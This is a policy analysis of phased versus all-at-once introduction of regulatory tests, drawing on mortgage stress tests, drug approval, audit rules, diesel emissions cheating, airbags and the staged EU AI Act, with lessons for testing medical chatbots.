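Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found that OFHEO estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed over 90 per cent of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed under 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, the ratio in recent data was 16.

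The original model predicted that about 0.5 per cent of the companies' mortgages would default over two years, in both 2007 and 2008. The actual rates were about 2 per cent and 2.5 per cent. Frame and colleagues had given the model the actual path of house prices for this comparison, so the error did not come from a wrong forecast of house prices.

OFHEO's imagined downturn was also too mild. House prices in it rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new borrowers are increasingly likely to default, and then fell by 11 per cent, compared with almost 18 per cent in the real downturn. Frame and colleagues are cautious about blaming OFHEO for the size of the fall, because a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it is worth. They are more critical of the initial rise.

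The test also excluded loans the companies would make later. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so even an accurate test of the loans they held in 2005 would have missed those defaults. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave future loans out because any assumption about them would be speculative.

Both companies passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in force. On 9 June 2008, OFHEO (2008) classified them as adequately capitalised based on their March figures. Its successor, FHFA, later published the June figures.

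| | Capital the stress test required | Capital held | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, 31 March 2008 | $23.1 billion | $47.7 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Fannie Mae, 30 June 2008 | $36.3 billion | $55.6 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Freddie Mac, 31 March 2008 | $26.1 billion | $42.2 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Freddie Mac, 30 June 2008 | $20.1 billion | $42.9 billion | $22.8 billion |

In early September 2008, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. Freddie Mac's capital surplus under the test had grown by about 40 per cent between March and June. FHFA had to set the test aside and use its discretion to classify the companies as undercapitalised, citing their weakening loans and inability to raise money.

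The reason OFHEO left the model unchanged for so long is less certain. Frame and colleagues believe that the duty to publish the test, the legal limits on its scenarios and the companies' political power together made changes very difficult. Congress wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce the results, so OFHEO put every equation and parameter into the regulation. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". Any material change then required amending the regulation. Publication also let the companies see which risks the model measured badly, and so which ones they could take without needing more capital.

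The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO began investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget barred it from spending the money until its director was replaced.

The regulation could be amended. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital Regulation* (2008), published that June, corrected equations that had recorded profits on some foreclosed loans. The correction would have raised Fannie Mae's requirement for the third quarter of 2006 from $22.5 billion to $32.0 billion, although both it and Freddie Mac would still have passed. The change took effect just over six months after consultation began. This suggests that legal procedure could delay a change by months but does not fully explain why OFHEO went six years without re-estimating the model.

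In the same consultation, mortgage insurers asked OFHEO to distinguish subprime and other unusual loans from safer ones. OFHEO welcomed the suggestion as a possible topic for a future rule. Less than eleven weeks after the amendment took effect, the government took over both companies.

Updating the model would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Frame and colleagues found that re-estimating it every quarter would have roughly halved its forecasting errors after 2006. On the mortgages they studied, the test would then have shown a shortfall in the fourth quarter of 2007, three quarters earlier than the original version. House prices were already falling by then, and forcing the companies to raise money or lend less might have made the crisis worse. The test could have given about two years' warning if OFHEO had also added more information about borrowers and used the house prices of the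 actual crash, but nobody knew those prices in 2006.

A pilot would probably have made officials more confident in the test. The model's errors were fairly small between 2002 and 2006, so even a four-year trial could have ended with a favourable report. Introducing the test one company at a time would not have helped much either, because it covered only two companies and they did similar business. OFHEO needed to keep checking the model's predictions against actual defaults after the test took effect, and to change the model when they diverged.

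### Proof that a drug works

From 1938, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. Congress added a requirement to show effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a tranquilliser sold in Europe, caused deaths and severe birth defects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). The drug had not reached the American market because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking its maker for more data. Congress passed the effectiveness requirement even though the scandal concerned safety and gave no evidence of how many other drugs were ineffective.

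The 1962 amendments required a company seeking approval for a new drug to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. This evidence had to come from "adequate and well controlled" studies, as Global Health Now explains. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. The law described the kind of evidence required but left the FDA, companies and researchers to work out which studies would provide it.

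This flexibility matters because drugs work in different ways. A company testing a headache pill might compare it with a placebo and ask patients how they feel two hours later, while one testing a cancer drug might compare it with the best existing treatment and count how many patients are alive after five years. If Congress had written the headache study into law, it would have been useless for the cancer drug. The FDA can also ask for better trial methods as researchers develop them, without waiting for Congress. Global Health Now credits the requirement with a sharp rise in the number of clinical trials, which gave researchers plenty of practice.

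Congress did not exempt drugs already on sale. About 4,000 drugs the FDA had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962 were still on the market, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. In June 1966, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate them. Thirty panels of six experts spent three years reviewing about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They relied on evidence that the companies submitted, and they rated each drug as effective, ineffective or somewhere in between.

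The panels found only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. Some of the rest were still useful. Each formulation had almost five approved uses on average, and one unproven use was enough to keep it out of the top group. Even so, the review exposed a large gap in the 1938 law, which for 24 years had let companies sell drugs without showing that they worked as labelled. The FDA then re-evaluated the panels' reports and published its initial findings.

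The panels finished nearly seven years after the law passed, and patients could keep buying unproven drugs in the meantime. The 1962 requirement was therefore only partly a simultaneous rollout. Every new drug had to meet it immediately, but new drugs reach the FDA one application at a time, and the thousands already on sale went through a separate review. An AI law could likewise treat chatbots released after a certain date differently from those already in use.

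In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and that its costs exceeded its benefits. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) describes how he used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the law. But the law applied to every new drug at once, so Peltzman had no comparison group, and companies and doctors might have become more cautious after thalidomide anyway. Congress has since passed several laws to speed up approvals, but has kept the requirement to prove that a drug works.

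### Whether timing was to blame

The chemical limits and the mortgage model were specific numbers in a regulation, and they stayed there long after better numbers were available. The drug law could remain the same while the studies improved. Entrenchment therefore seems to result more from fixing the method in law than from adopting the requirement all at once. If Congress had phased in the 1968 chemical limits over ten years, one industry at a time, every industry would still have ended up with the 1968 limits.

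But the drug law also put the burden of proof on the company, which could not sell a new drug until it had the evidence. OSHA bore the burden when it wanted a stricter limit. Scientific uncertainty therefore keeps a new drug off the market but leaves an old chemical limit in force. A chatbot law that made companies prove their products safe would give them a reason to help develop a convincing test, whereas they would benefit from an inconclusive test if the agency had to prove each chatbot dangerous.

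The regulators also had different powers. The FDA could block a drug or demand more data, while OFHEO could not even bring a lawsuit on its own behalf. Some American AI bills leave the testing method unspecified, as the drug law did, but doing so might have made things worse at OFHEO, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have privately pressed the agency for lenient assumptions. Publishing the model at least let investors and economists check the results, and Frame and colleagues could reconstruct the test's failure only because OFHEO had published its equations.

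Some things are also easier to test than others. A drug trial can measure directly whether patients get better. A stress test predicts what would happen in a crash that may come once in several decades, so a bad test can look accurate for years. Researchers could test a medical chatbot much as they test a drug, by following its users and counting missed emergencies. A test of whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe is more like a stress test. There are too few cases, and too many differences between them, to say how much each difference mattered.

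A regulator can avoid some of these problems by specifying how a test will be updated instead of what it contains. OFHEO could have published a rule that re-estimated the model every quarter from the latest seven years of loans, as Frame and colleagues did in their reconstruction. Outsiders with the data could still have checked each result, and the numbers would have changed without a new regulation. For the chatbots, the law could set out how the health agency collects and checks 1,000 new messages each year. This would keep the questions fresh, but it would not correct a flaw in the procedure, such as leaving out harmless headaches.

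## Case histories of tests phased in

A regulator that introduces a test in steps has a chance to correct it before the last step. American regulators corrected their audits of company controls this way, but the last step never took effect. European regulators lowered the limit on diesel exhaust several times while keeping a laboratory test that carmakers had learned to beat. In the United States, the first phase-in of automatic crash protection ended before anyone could see that the crash test encouraged airbags that killed children. Like the simultaneous cases, these are well known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often staging works.

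### Audits of company controls

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year, and an outside auditor must check them too. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as a rule that whoever orders goods cannot also approve the payment.

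The SEC phased in the auditor's check by company size. Companies with publicly held shares worth at least $75 million began in 2004, and smaller ones were to follow. Auditors followed Auditing Standard No. 2, written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the same act had created.

Treasury & Risk's *SEC Nixes Small Biz Sarbox Exemption* (2011) reports that many companies complained about the cost. Much of it came from over-testing, as auditors worked through long lists of controls, including some whose failure could hardly have caused a serious error in the accounts. An auditor might, for example, spend days on how a small branch handled its petty cash.

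In June 2007, the board published a replacement, PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), telling auditors to concentrate on the greatest risks and do less work at simpler companies. The SEC (2007) approved it in July, saying it should reduce unnecessary costs, "especially for smaller public companies". According to a PCAOB note, it applied to financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. The small companies had not yet had a compulsory audit of their controls when the standard was replaced.

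The correction came about three years after the first audits, whereas most of OSHA's chemical limits have lasted for decades. Congress had set the duty in law but left the method to the board, which could replace its own standard without a new act of Congress. The companies already covered also wanted the change, because it would save them money.

If auditors had approved weak controls, the companies would have had no reason to complain, just as employers had no reason to complain about OSHA's lenient chemical limits. The first stage therefore showed that the audits cost too much, but it was a poor way to find out whether they missed fraud.

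The SEC kept postponing the last stage. In October 2009, it announced what it called the final delay, under which small companies would need an auditor's report for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2010, according to Pillsbury's *Dodd-Frank Act Exempts Non-Accelerated Filers from Auditor*. In July 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies below the $75 million threshold. The exemption covered nearly 6,000 companies, which made up about 6 per cent of US equity capital. Their managers still had to assess the controls.

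One can read this as staging at its best. Some of an audit's costs don't shrink in proportion to the company, so a fee that a large company can easily afford can hurt a small one. Starting with the large companies gave Congress time to see what the audits cost and decide that auditing the small companies, which made up the last 6 per cent of capital, was not worth it.

But Congress cancelled the last stage after the board had replaced the standard. A 2011 SEC study found that costs had declined and that investors valued the auditor's opinion, Treasury & Risk reported. The study covered companies worth between $75 million and $250 million and recommended no new exemptions, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The smallest companies never had to undergo the cheaper audit that the board had designed partly for them, so Congress had no direct evidence of what it would have cost them.

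Congress also asked its audit office, the GAO, to examine the effects of the exemption. WilmerHale's *GAO Issues Report on Internal Control Audits for Small Companies* summarises the GAO's finding that exempt companies had more financial restatements (corrections to published accounts) than companies that had to have the audit. This does not prove that audits would have prevented the errors, because the exempt companies were smaller and probably had fewer accountants, so they might have made more mistakes under any rule.

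The postponements fit Martinelli and Tommasi's warning that a staged plan depends on later governments to finish it. Each delay gave small companies another year to lobby, while large companies had already paid to set up their systems and had less reason to fight. If all companies had started in 2004, thousands of small ones would have paid to comply with the bad standard. They might also have forced a faster correction or persuaded Congress to repeal the requirement.

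### A laboratory test for car exhaust

Manufacturers must show that a new car model meets pollution limits before they can sell it in the European Union. Until 2017, they did this with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A driver ran the car on rollers for about 20 minutes, covering the equivalent of 11 kilometres with gentle acceleration, while instruments measured the exhaust. The pattern of speeds was the same for every model, and manufacturers knew it exactly.

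The EU lowered its limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs, from diesel cars in stages, from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 for new models from 2014. Emissions on the road did not fall as much. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), the European Commission acknowledged that vehicle emissions of regulated pollutants had generally fallen substantially, but that NOx emissions from diesel engines had not.

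A gap of this kind can arise without secret software. Removing NOx can use extra fuel or wear out parts, so a manufacturer gains by running the cleaning system fully only in the conditions that the test covers. In other conditions, such as a cold morning or a fast motorway, the engine can switch to a cheaper setting. Lowering the limit without changing the test made this practice more valuable, because meeting the limit honestly became more expensive.

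Officials knew about the problem well before the scandal. In January 2011, the European Commission set up a working group of all interested stakeholders to develop a test done on real roads. Its research centre published feasibility studies in 2011 and 2013, according to a later Commission regulation. The EU adopted the first part of the test only in May 2015.

The cheating was discovered in the United States, and outsiders found the first evidence. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. The ICCT expected the cars to be clean, because American limits were stricter, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Two of the three, both Volkswagens, emitted many times the legal limit.

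American regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen to explain its cars' emissions. In September 2015, after they threatened to withhold approval for its next models, the company admitted that its software detected the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and much less on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx the standard allowed. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

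European regulators had already found that the laboratory test was a bad guide to pollution on the road, and they would probably have replaced it without the scandal. They were much less likely to find out why it was a bad guide, because their engineers were designing a better test for future models, not searching the software of cars that had already passed. A road test makes software that cheats on tests less useful even if nobody discovers it, since a car cannot as easily tell an official drive from an ordinary one. But it would have done nothing about the millions of cars already sold.

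### The road test and its tolerance factors

For the new test, technicians attach a portable measuring system to a car and drive it in ordinary traffic. The EU phased in the consequences of a bad result. At first, manufacturers had to measure emissions on the road but didn't have to meet a limit there. The EU then set a road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams by a tolerance called a conformity factor.

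| Start date for new diesel models | Most NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | No limit, measurement only |
| September 2017 | 168 mg/km (2.1 × 80) |
| January 2020 | 120 mg/km (1.5 × 80), cut to about 114 before it took effect |

The dates and original factors come from ICCT (2016), which puts the start of monitoring in January 2016. *Real Driving Emissions*, published by AECC, an association of companies that make emissions-control equipment, puts it in April.

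The monitoring phase carried no penalty for high road emissions, but it could still reveal gaming because each new model also had to pass the laboratory test. A gap between 70 milligrams in the laboratory and 500 on the road would expose it. A health agency could likewise compare each chatbot's official score with its answers to a sample of real patients. The comparison works only if companies can't influence the second measurement as easily as the first.

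However, the EU had fixed the tolerance factors before monitoring began. It adopted them in October 2015, a month after Volkswagen's admission, along with the dates on which they would apply. The European Commission said the two steps were meant to let manufacturers adapt gradually. The timetable did not depend on the results of the first road measurements.

The EU changed the test during the rollout. In December 2016, it added emissions from cold engines and a limit on the number of particles. In May 2018, it added checks on cars already in use and reduced the allowance for measurement error, which lowered the 2020 factor from 1.5 to 1.43. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017) also called for closer supervision of manufacturers' emissions-control strategies when authorities approve a model.

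In 2020, the European Parliament wanted to abolish the tolerances by 30 September 2022, according to the Council of the European Union (2020). Parliament argued that cars should by then meet the limit on the road, with no allowance for the uncertainty of the portable equipment. Manufacturers could regard the factor of 2.1 as a first step towards a stricter test, but for people living beside busy roads it meant that new cars could emit more than twice a limit that was already law.

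The road test seems to have worked. DieselNet's *EU* credits it with forcing manufacturers to install more robust NOx control systems. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the test a "game-changer" in its title. The centre helped to develop the test, so it is not neutral, but it drew on emissions data it had collected since 2016.

### Airbags and the average man

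In a frontal crash, a driver without a seat belt keeps moving forward, and an airbag has to inflate before they reach the steering wheel. In 1984, when few Americans wore belts, the US government required new cars to protect people in the front seats automatically, with either airbags or belts that fastened themselves.

The US rule requiring automatic belts or airbags covered 10 per cent of each manufacturer's cars in model year 1987, 25 per cent in 1988, 40 per cent in 1989 and all of them from September 1989. Manufacturers met these targets on schedule, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Occupant Protection* (1992) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety. Many manufacturers used automatic belts at first. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory, again in steps, for all cars by September 1997 and light trucks a year later.

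To check compliance, testers crashed a car into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour with dummies the size of an average man. The forces on the dummies' heads and chests had to stay below set limits, whether or not the dummies wore belts. Without a belt, a heavy dummy flies forward quickly, so the airbag must inflate fast and hard enough to stop it.

An airbag pushes hardest as it starts to inflate, so it is most dangerous to people close to it. A baby in a rear-facing seat has its head almost against the dashboard, an unbelted child slides forward when the driver brakes, and short drivers often sit close to the wheel. An airbag that passed the test could break such a person's skull or neck in a low-speed crash that left everyone else without serious injury. The test could not detect this danger because it used a dummy that sat well back, and none the size of a child or a small woman.

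Manufacturers said that protecting the average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash might require airbags that inflate very fast. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) replied that the rule did not require airbags to inflate with the same force in slow crashes. A manufacturer could fit an airbag with two levels of power, or a sensor that switched it off for a child, but the test gave cars no credit for these features. NHTSA also conceded that many cars would fail the 30-mile-per-hour test if their manufacturers made the airbags substantially weaker.

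According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the government had discussed the risk airbags posed to people sitting too close since 1977. In 1981, a contractor reported that it had built and tested devices to protect children, including airbags with two levels of power. In the 1984 rule, the government admitted that it could not be certain airbags would never kill a child. In 1991, before any baby had been hurt, NHTSA warned parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of airbags.

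Nobody knew how many people airbags would kill. The 1992 evaluation reviewed 240 fatal cases in one database and 198 fatal or serious ones in another, and found no pattern of unexpected problems with airbags or automatic belts that people used fully. It had little chance of finding the danger to children, because manufacturers had built very few passenger airbags by then. Its main finding also concerned people who wore all their belts, while most of the children who later died were unbelted or in rear-facing seats.

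NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) shows how the deaths rose as passenger airbags spread. The second column below is the sum of its figures for each model year and does not account for cars that had since been scrapped.

| Year | Vehicles with passenger airbags, in millions | Children killed by airbags | All people killed by airbags |
|---|---|---|---|
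| 1992 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1993 | 2.0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994 | 7.9 | 5 | 13 |
| 1995 | 17.9 | 8 | 14 |
| 1996 | 28.1 | 25 | 34 |
| 1997 | 41.8 | 31 | 52 |

The 1987–89 phase-in ended before an airbag first killed a child. Airbags also killed few people each year compared with the number they saved, which NHTSA estimated at 1,828 in total by February 1997. But only 189 of those saved were passengers, and by then passenger airbags had killed 38 children and two adults.

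### Whether a pilot would have found the danger

In early 1977, the government arranged a pilot in which manufacturers would offer 500,000 cars with automatic protection, probably airbags, to volunteer buyers. A few months later, it dropped the pilot and announced a requirement for all cars, which a later administration withdrew in 1981.

Figures from the 1990s give a rough idea of what the trial could have shown. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* gives a rate for 1996–97 of 80 child deaths per 100 million vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one vehicle on the road for a year). At that rate, the expected number of deaths in a fleet of 500,000 cars would be 0.4 a year, or 1.6 over four years. If the deaths were independent, the chance of at least one in four years would be about 80 per cent, but of two or more only about 47 per cent. Investigators might well have treated a single death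 as a freak accident.

The true figures could have been higher or lower. Airbags in the 1970s had different designs, and children then were less likely to wear belts. People who chose to buy a car with an airbag might also have been unusually careful parents.

A simultaneous rollout would have exposed the danger sooner. At the same rate, 15.5 million vehicles, about the number sold in 2000, would lead to roughly 12 child deaths a year. A pattern would probably have been visible within two years, but by then another year's worth of dangerous cars would have been on the road. In 1996, NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* estimated that if every car and light truck had the airbags of that time, they would kill 128 children a year. They would also save more than 3,000 people, so protecting the children by slowing the whole requirement would have led to far more deaths than it prevented. It would have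 been better to add a child dummy to the test, which officials could have done without waiting for a death.

### Repairing the crash test

NHTSA asked for ideas on reducing the danger in November 1995. In August 1996, American carmakers petitioned it to replace the crash test with a sled test, in which a car, or just its interior, stops sharply on a track without hitting anything. The sled test would let them sell weaker airbags quickly, without crashing every model again. NHTSA proposed a temporary change on 6 January 1997, and it took effect on 19 March, just over ten weeks later.

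NHTSA found that a car with no airbag could pass the carmakers' first version of the replacement sled test. The carmakers suggested a harsher version, but one car without an airbag still narrowly passed the existing limits, so NHTSA's final rule added limits on neck injuries. The agency still thought a full crash was the better test, because a sled test ignores how the car's body crumples, but it accepted the sled test to get weaker airbags on the road.

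Some safety groups objected that weaker airbags would lead to more adult deaths. NHTSA accepted that, in the short term, the change might cause more deaths than it prevented. But it argued that a safety device should not kill young children in minor crashes, and that parents might turn against airbags altogether if one did. More test data could not have settled this, because it was a judgement about whose lives to protect first.

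Early results were better than the critics feared. NHTSA's 2000 rule reports that the rate of deaths caused by airbags was 66 per cent lower in 1998 models than in 1996 and 1997 models, over each group's first 27 months on the road. Crash data up to then showed no sign that adults had lost protection. Part of the improvement came from more young children riding in the back. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of babies and toddlers seated there rose from about 70 per cent in 1995 to about 90 per cent in 1999.

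The same rule finally added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old, and brought back a crash test for unbelted dummies in place of the sled test. NHTSA provisionally set the top speed of that crash at 25 miles per hour, rather than 30, while it collected more data. Manufacturers had to meet the new requirements for a growing share of their vehicles between September 2003 and August 2006. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child deaths caused by airbags in vehicles from model year 2004 or later.

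This second phase-in was better designed than the first. From the start, it covered the people most at risk, and NHTSA had said in advance which number it might change and what it needed to learn before changing it. But it came 19 years after the 1984 rule, and by 2009 NHTSA had counted 191 children killed by airbags.

### Who was able to see each flaw

The three cases differ most in who noticed the flaw and what they needed in order to notice it.

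| | Company audits | Car exhaust | Airbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged by | Company size | Strictness of the limit, then penalties on the road | Share of new vehicles |
| Main flaw | Needless testing | Gaming | Rare deaths among people unlike the dummy |
| Who noticed | Companies paying for the audits | Officials saw the gap, outside researchers found the first evidence of cheating | Government crash investigators |
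| When it showed | Soon after the first stage | After years of use | After millions of sales |
| What changed | A new standard within three years, then no last stage | A road test with tighter tolerances | A temporary test in 1997, new dummies from 2003 |

Excessive cost affects nearly every company in the first stage, so *p* in the detection formula is close to one and even five audits would reveal it. The people who notice it also have a reason to speak up. A pilot of the medical chatbot test would probably show that the paperwork takes too long, as well as section 404 did. The agency should expect most early complaints to be about cost or paperwork, and should not take a fall in complaints as a sign that the test detects dangerous chatbots.

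Companies that game a test keep quiet about it, so the Volkswagen case depended on independent measurement. The researchers needed to test only three cars. An AI law could allow similar checks in its first stage by giving outside researchers access to the same chatbots that patients use. Otherwise, a company could send the agency a specially prepared version.

A rare fault harms more people when more people use the product. Suppose a fault that the chatbot test misses kills one user in two million each year. If the companies in the first stage have five million users between them, two or three people would die in a typical year. In a later stage with 100 million users, there would be about 50 deaths a year, similar to the number caused by airbags in 1997.

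NHTSA could count airbag deaths because the injuries were so unusual for the crashes involved. If a child has a broken neck and the car has only a dented bumper, an investigator will quickly suspect the airbag. But a patient who dies of a stroke after a chatbot told them to rest looks like any other stroke patient, and the doctor may never hear about the chatbot. Adding users to the rollout will not help detect this kind of flaw unless someone asks the family what advice the patient received.

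## Staged AI laws in the European Union and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea are both introducing general AI laws in stages. The EU scheduled its most demanding testing duties last, then postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to begin. It postponed them because the test methods and the authorities meant to supervise them were not ready, not because anyone had applied the tests under the law and found them faulty.

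### The EU timetable

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The table shows when its main parts apply under the 2026 amendment. Most dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The date for older general-purpose models comes from the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

| Date | What applies |
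|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, plus powers to enforce the general-purpose duties with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025, and a deadline for every country to have a supervised trial scheme |
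| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I |

Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's online guide *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts job applications and software that scores exams. Annex I covers products that have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. The invented medical chatbot from earlier sections would probably fall under Annex I if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so its maker would not face the high-risk rules until 2028.

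The EU staged its requirements mainly by who is covered, and it delayed fines for general-purpose models. It fixed each date in law, and no step depends on the results of an earlier one.

### Where the test methods were meant to come from

The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023, before the act had passed, the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for them to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

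The Commission checks each finished standard against the act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that meet the standard are then presumed to comply with the act, so a public authority that disagrees has to prove its case. If a standard on accuracy adopted the invented chatbot test, an authority that found a chatbot sending every user to hospital would have to argue against the presumption that the chatbot complied. An error in a harmonised standard can therefore do more damage than the same error in an ordinary technical guide.

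CEN and CENELEC were supposed to have the standards ready by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that a senior official at the Dutch data protection authority had warned in December 2024 that a lot of work remained.

About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that the drafts' main problems were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The Commission also rejected using an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a shortcut, because it found that the standard's idea of risk and its purpose differed from those of the AI Act.

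Unlike OSHA with its copied standards, the Commission caught this mismatch before it had any legal effect. However, the officials were only reading documents, without testing any AI systems. That kind of review can reveal a vague requirement, but it could miss a clearly written test that passes dangerous products.

By October 2025, the standards bodies were under pressure to finish. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to public consultation, but if the result was positive, the organisations could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard.

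This shortcut could let a standard take effect with a known flaw. If a hospital pointed out during the consultation that the chatbot test included no cases of harmless headaches, the first version could still be published without them. Companies would then build their records and software around that version while the committee worked on the second. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to publish the reference, but it would then be withholding a standard that companies had been waiting for since 2025.

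The first standard written for the act, on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and consistency in how companies develop and maintain AI systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists the risk management standard as a draft. A company can therefore show that it organises its work properly, but it has no harmonised standard for deciding whether a CV-sorting system makes too many mistakes.

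The European Parliament or a member state can later object to a flawed standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep it, restrict it or withdraw the reference to it. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. In principle, these powers make a flawed test easier to replace than OSHA's chemical limits, but nobody has used them on an AI standard yet.

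Someone outside the committee would first have to notice the flaw. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that the committee needs companies' technical knowledge, and cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, reported that she had still asked for more openness.

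### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before companies would otherwise have had to start following the high-risk rules for Annex III.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
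|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A supervised trial scheme in every country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

These dates come from a summary by the law firm Cooley. The EU said it moved the high-risk dates mainly because the standards, other guidance and national enforcement authorities were late. It argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much to be justified.

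The Commission had first proposed a more flexible schedule. It would have announced when standards or other compliance tools were ready, and the rules would then have applied six months later to Annex III systems and twelve months later to regulated products. If the tools were never ready, the rules would still have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Business groups disagreed about this plan. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates to depend on the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that businesses would face an uncertain deadline, because the Commission could begin the countdown at any time.

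In March 2026, the member states' governments and the Parliament's committees both chose fixed dates. They picked the latest dates the Commission's plan would have allowed, so the rules can no longer start early if the standards arrive early. But companies can plan around a fixed date, and those that help write the standards cannot gain extra months by working slowly.

Neither version made the dates depend on whether the tests worked. The Commission's plan required a standard to be available, and the Commission would have checked it against the act, but nobody would have had to try it on a real product first. A more cautious condition might have required two independent assessors to apply the draft standard to the same 20 products and agree on at least 18.

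Critics saw the postponement as a loss of protection. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the whole package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech said people would have even less protection against harmful AI. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe thought the extra time was reasonable.

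The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical, but it estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. A fair comparison would also need an estimate of what people lose when, for example, an unfair hiring system stays in use for another 16 months.

The critics did win a change that could help regulators learn. A company can decide that its system falls outside the high-risk category because the system performs only a narrow task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these companies to register their systems in an EU database, but legislators kept a simpler version of the requirement. Authorities will therefore be able to see who has claimed the exemption and check some of the claims.

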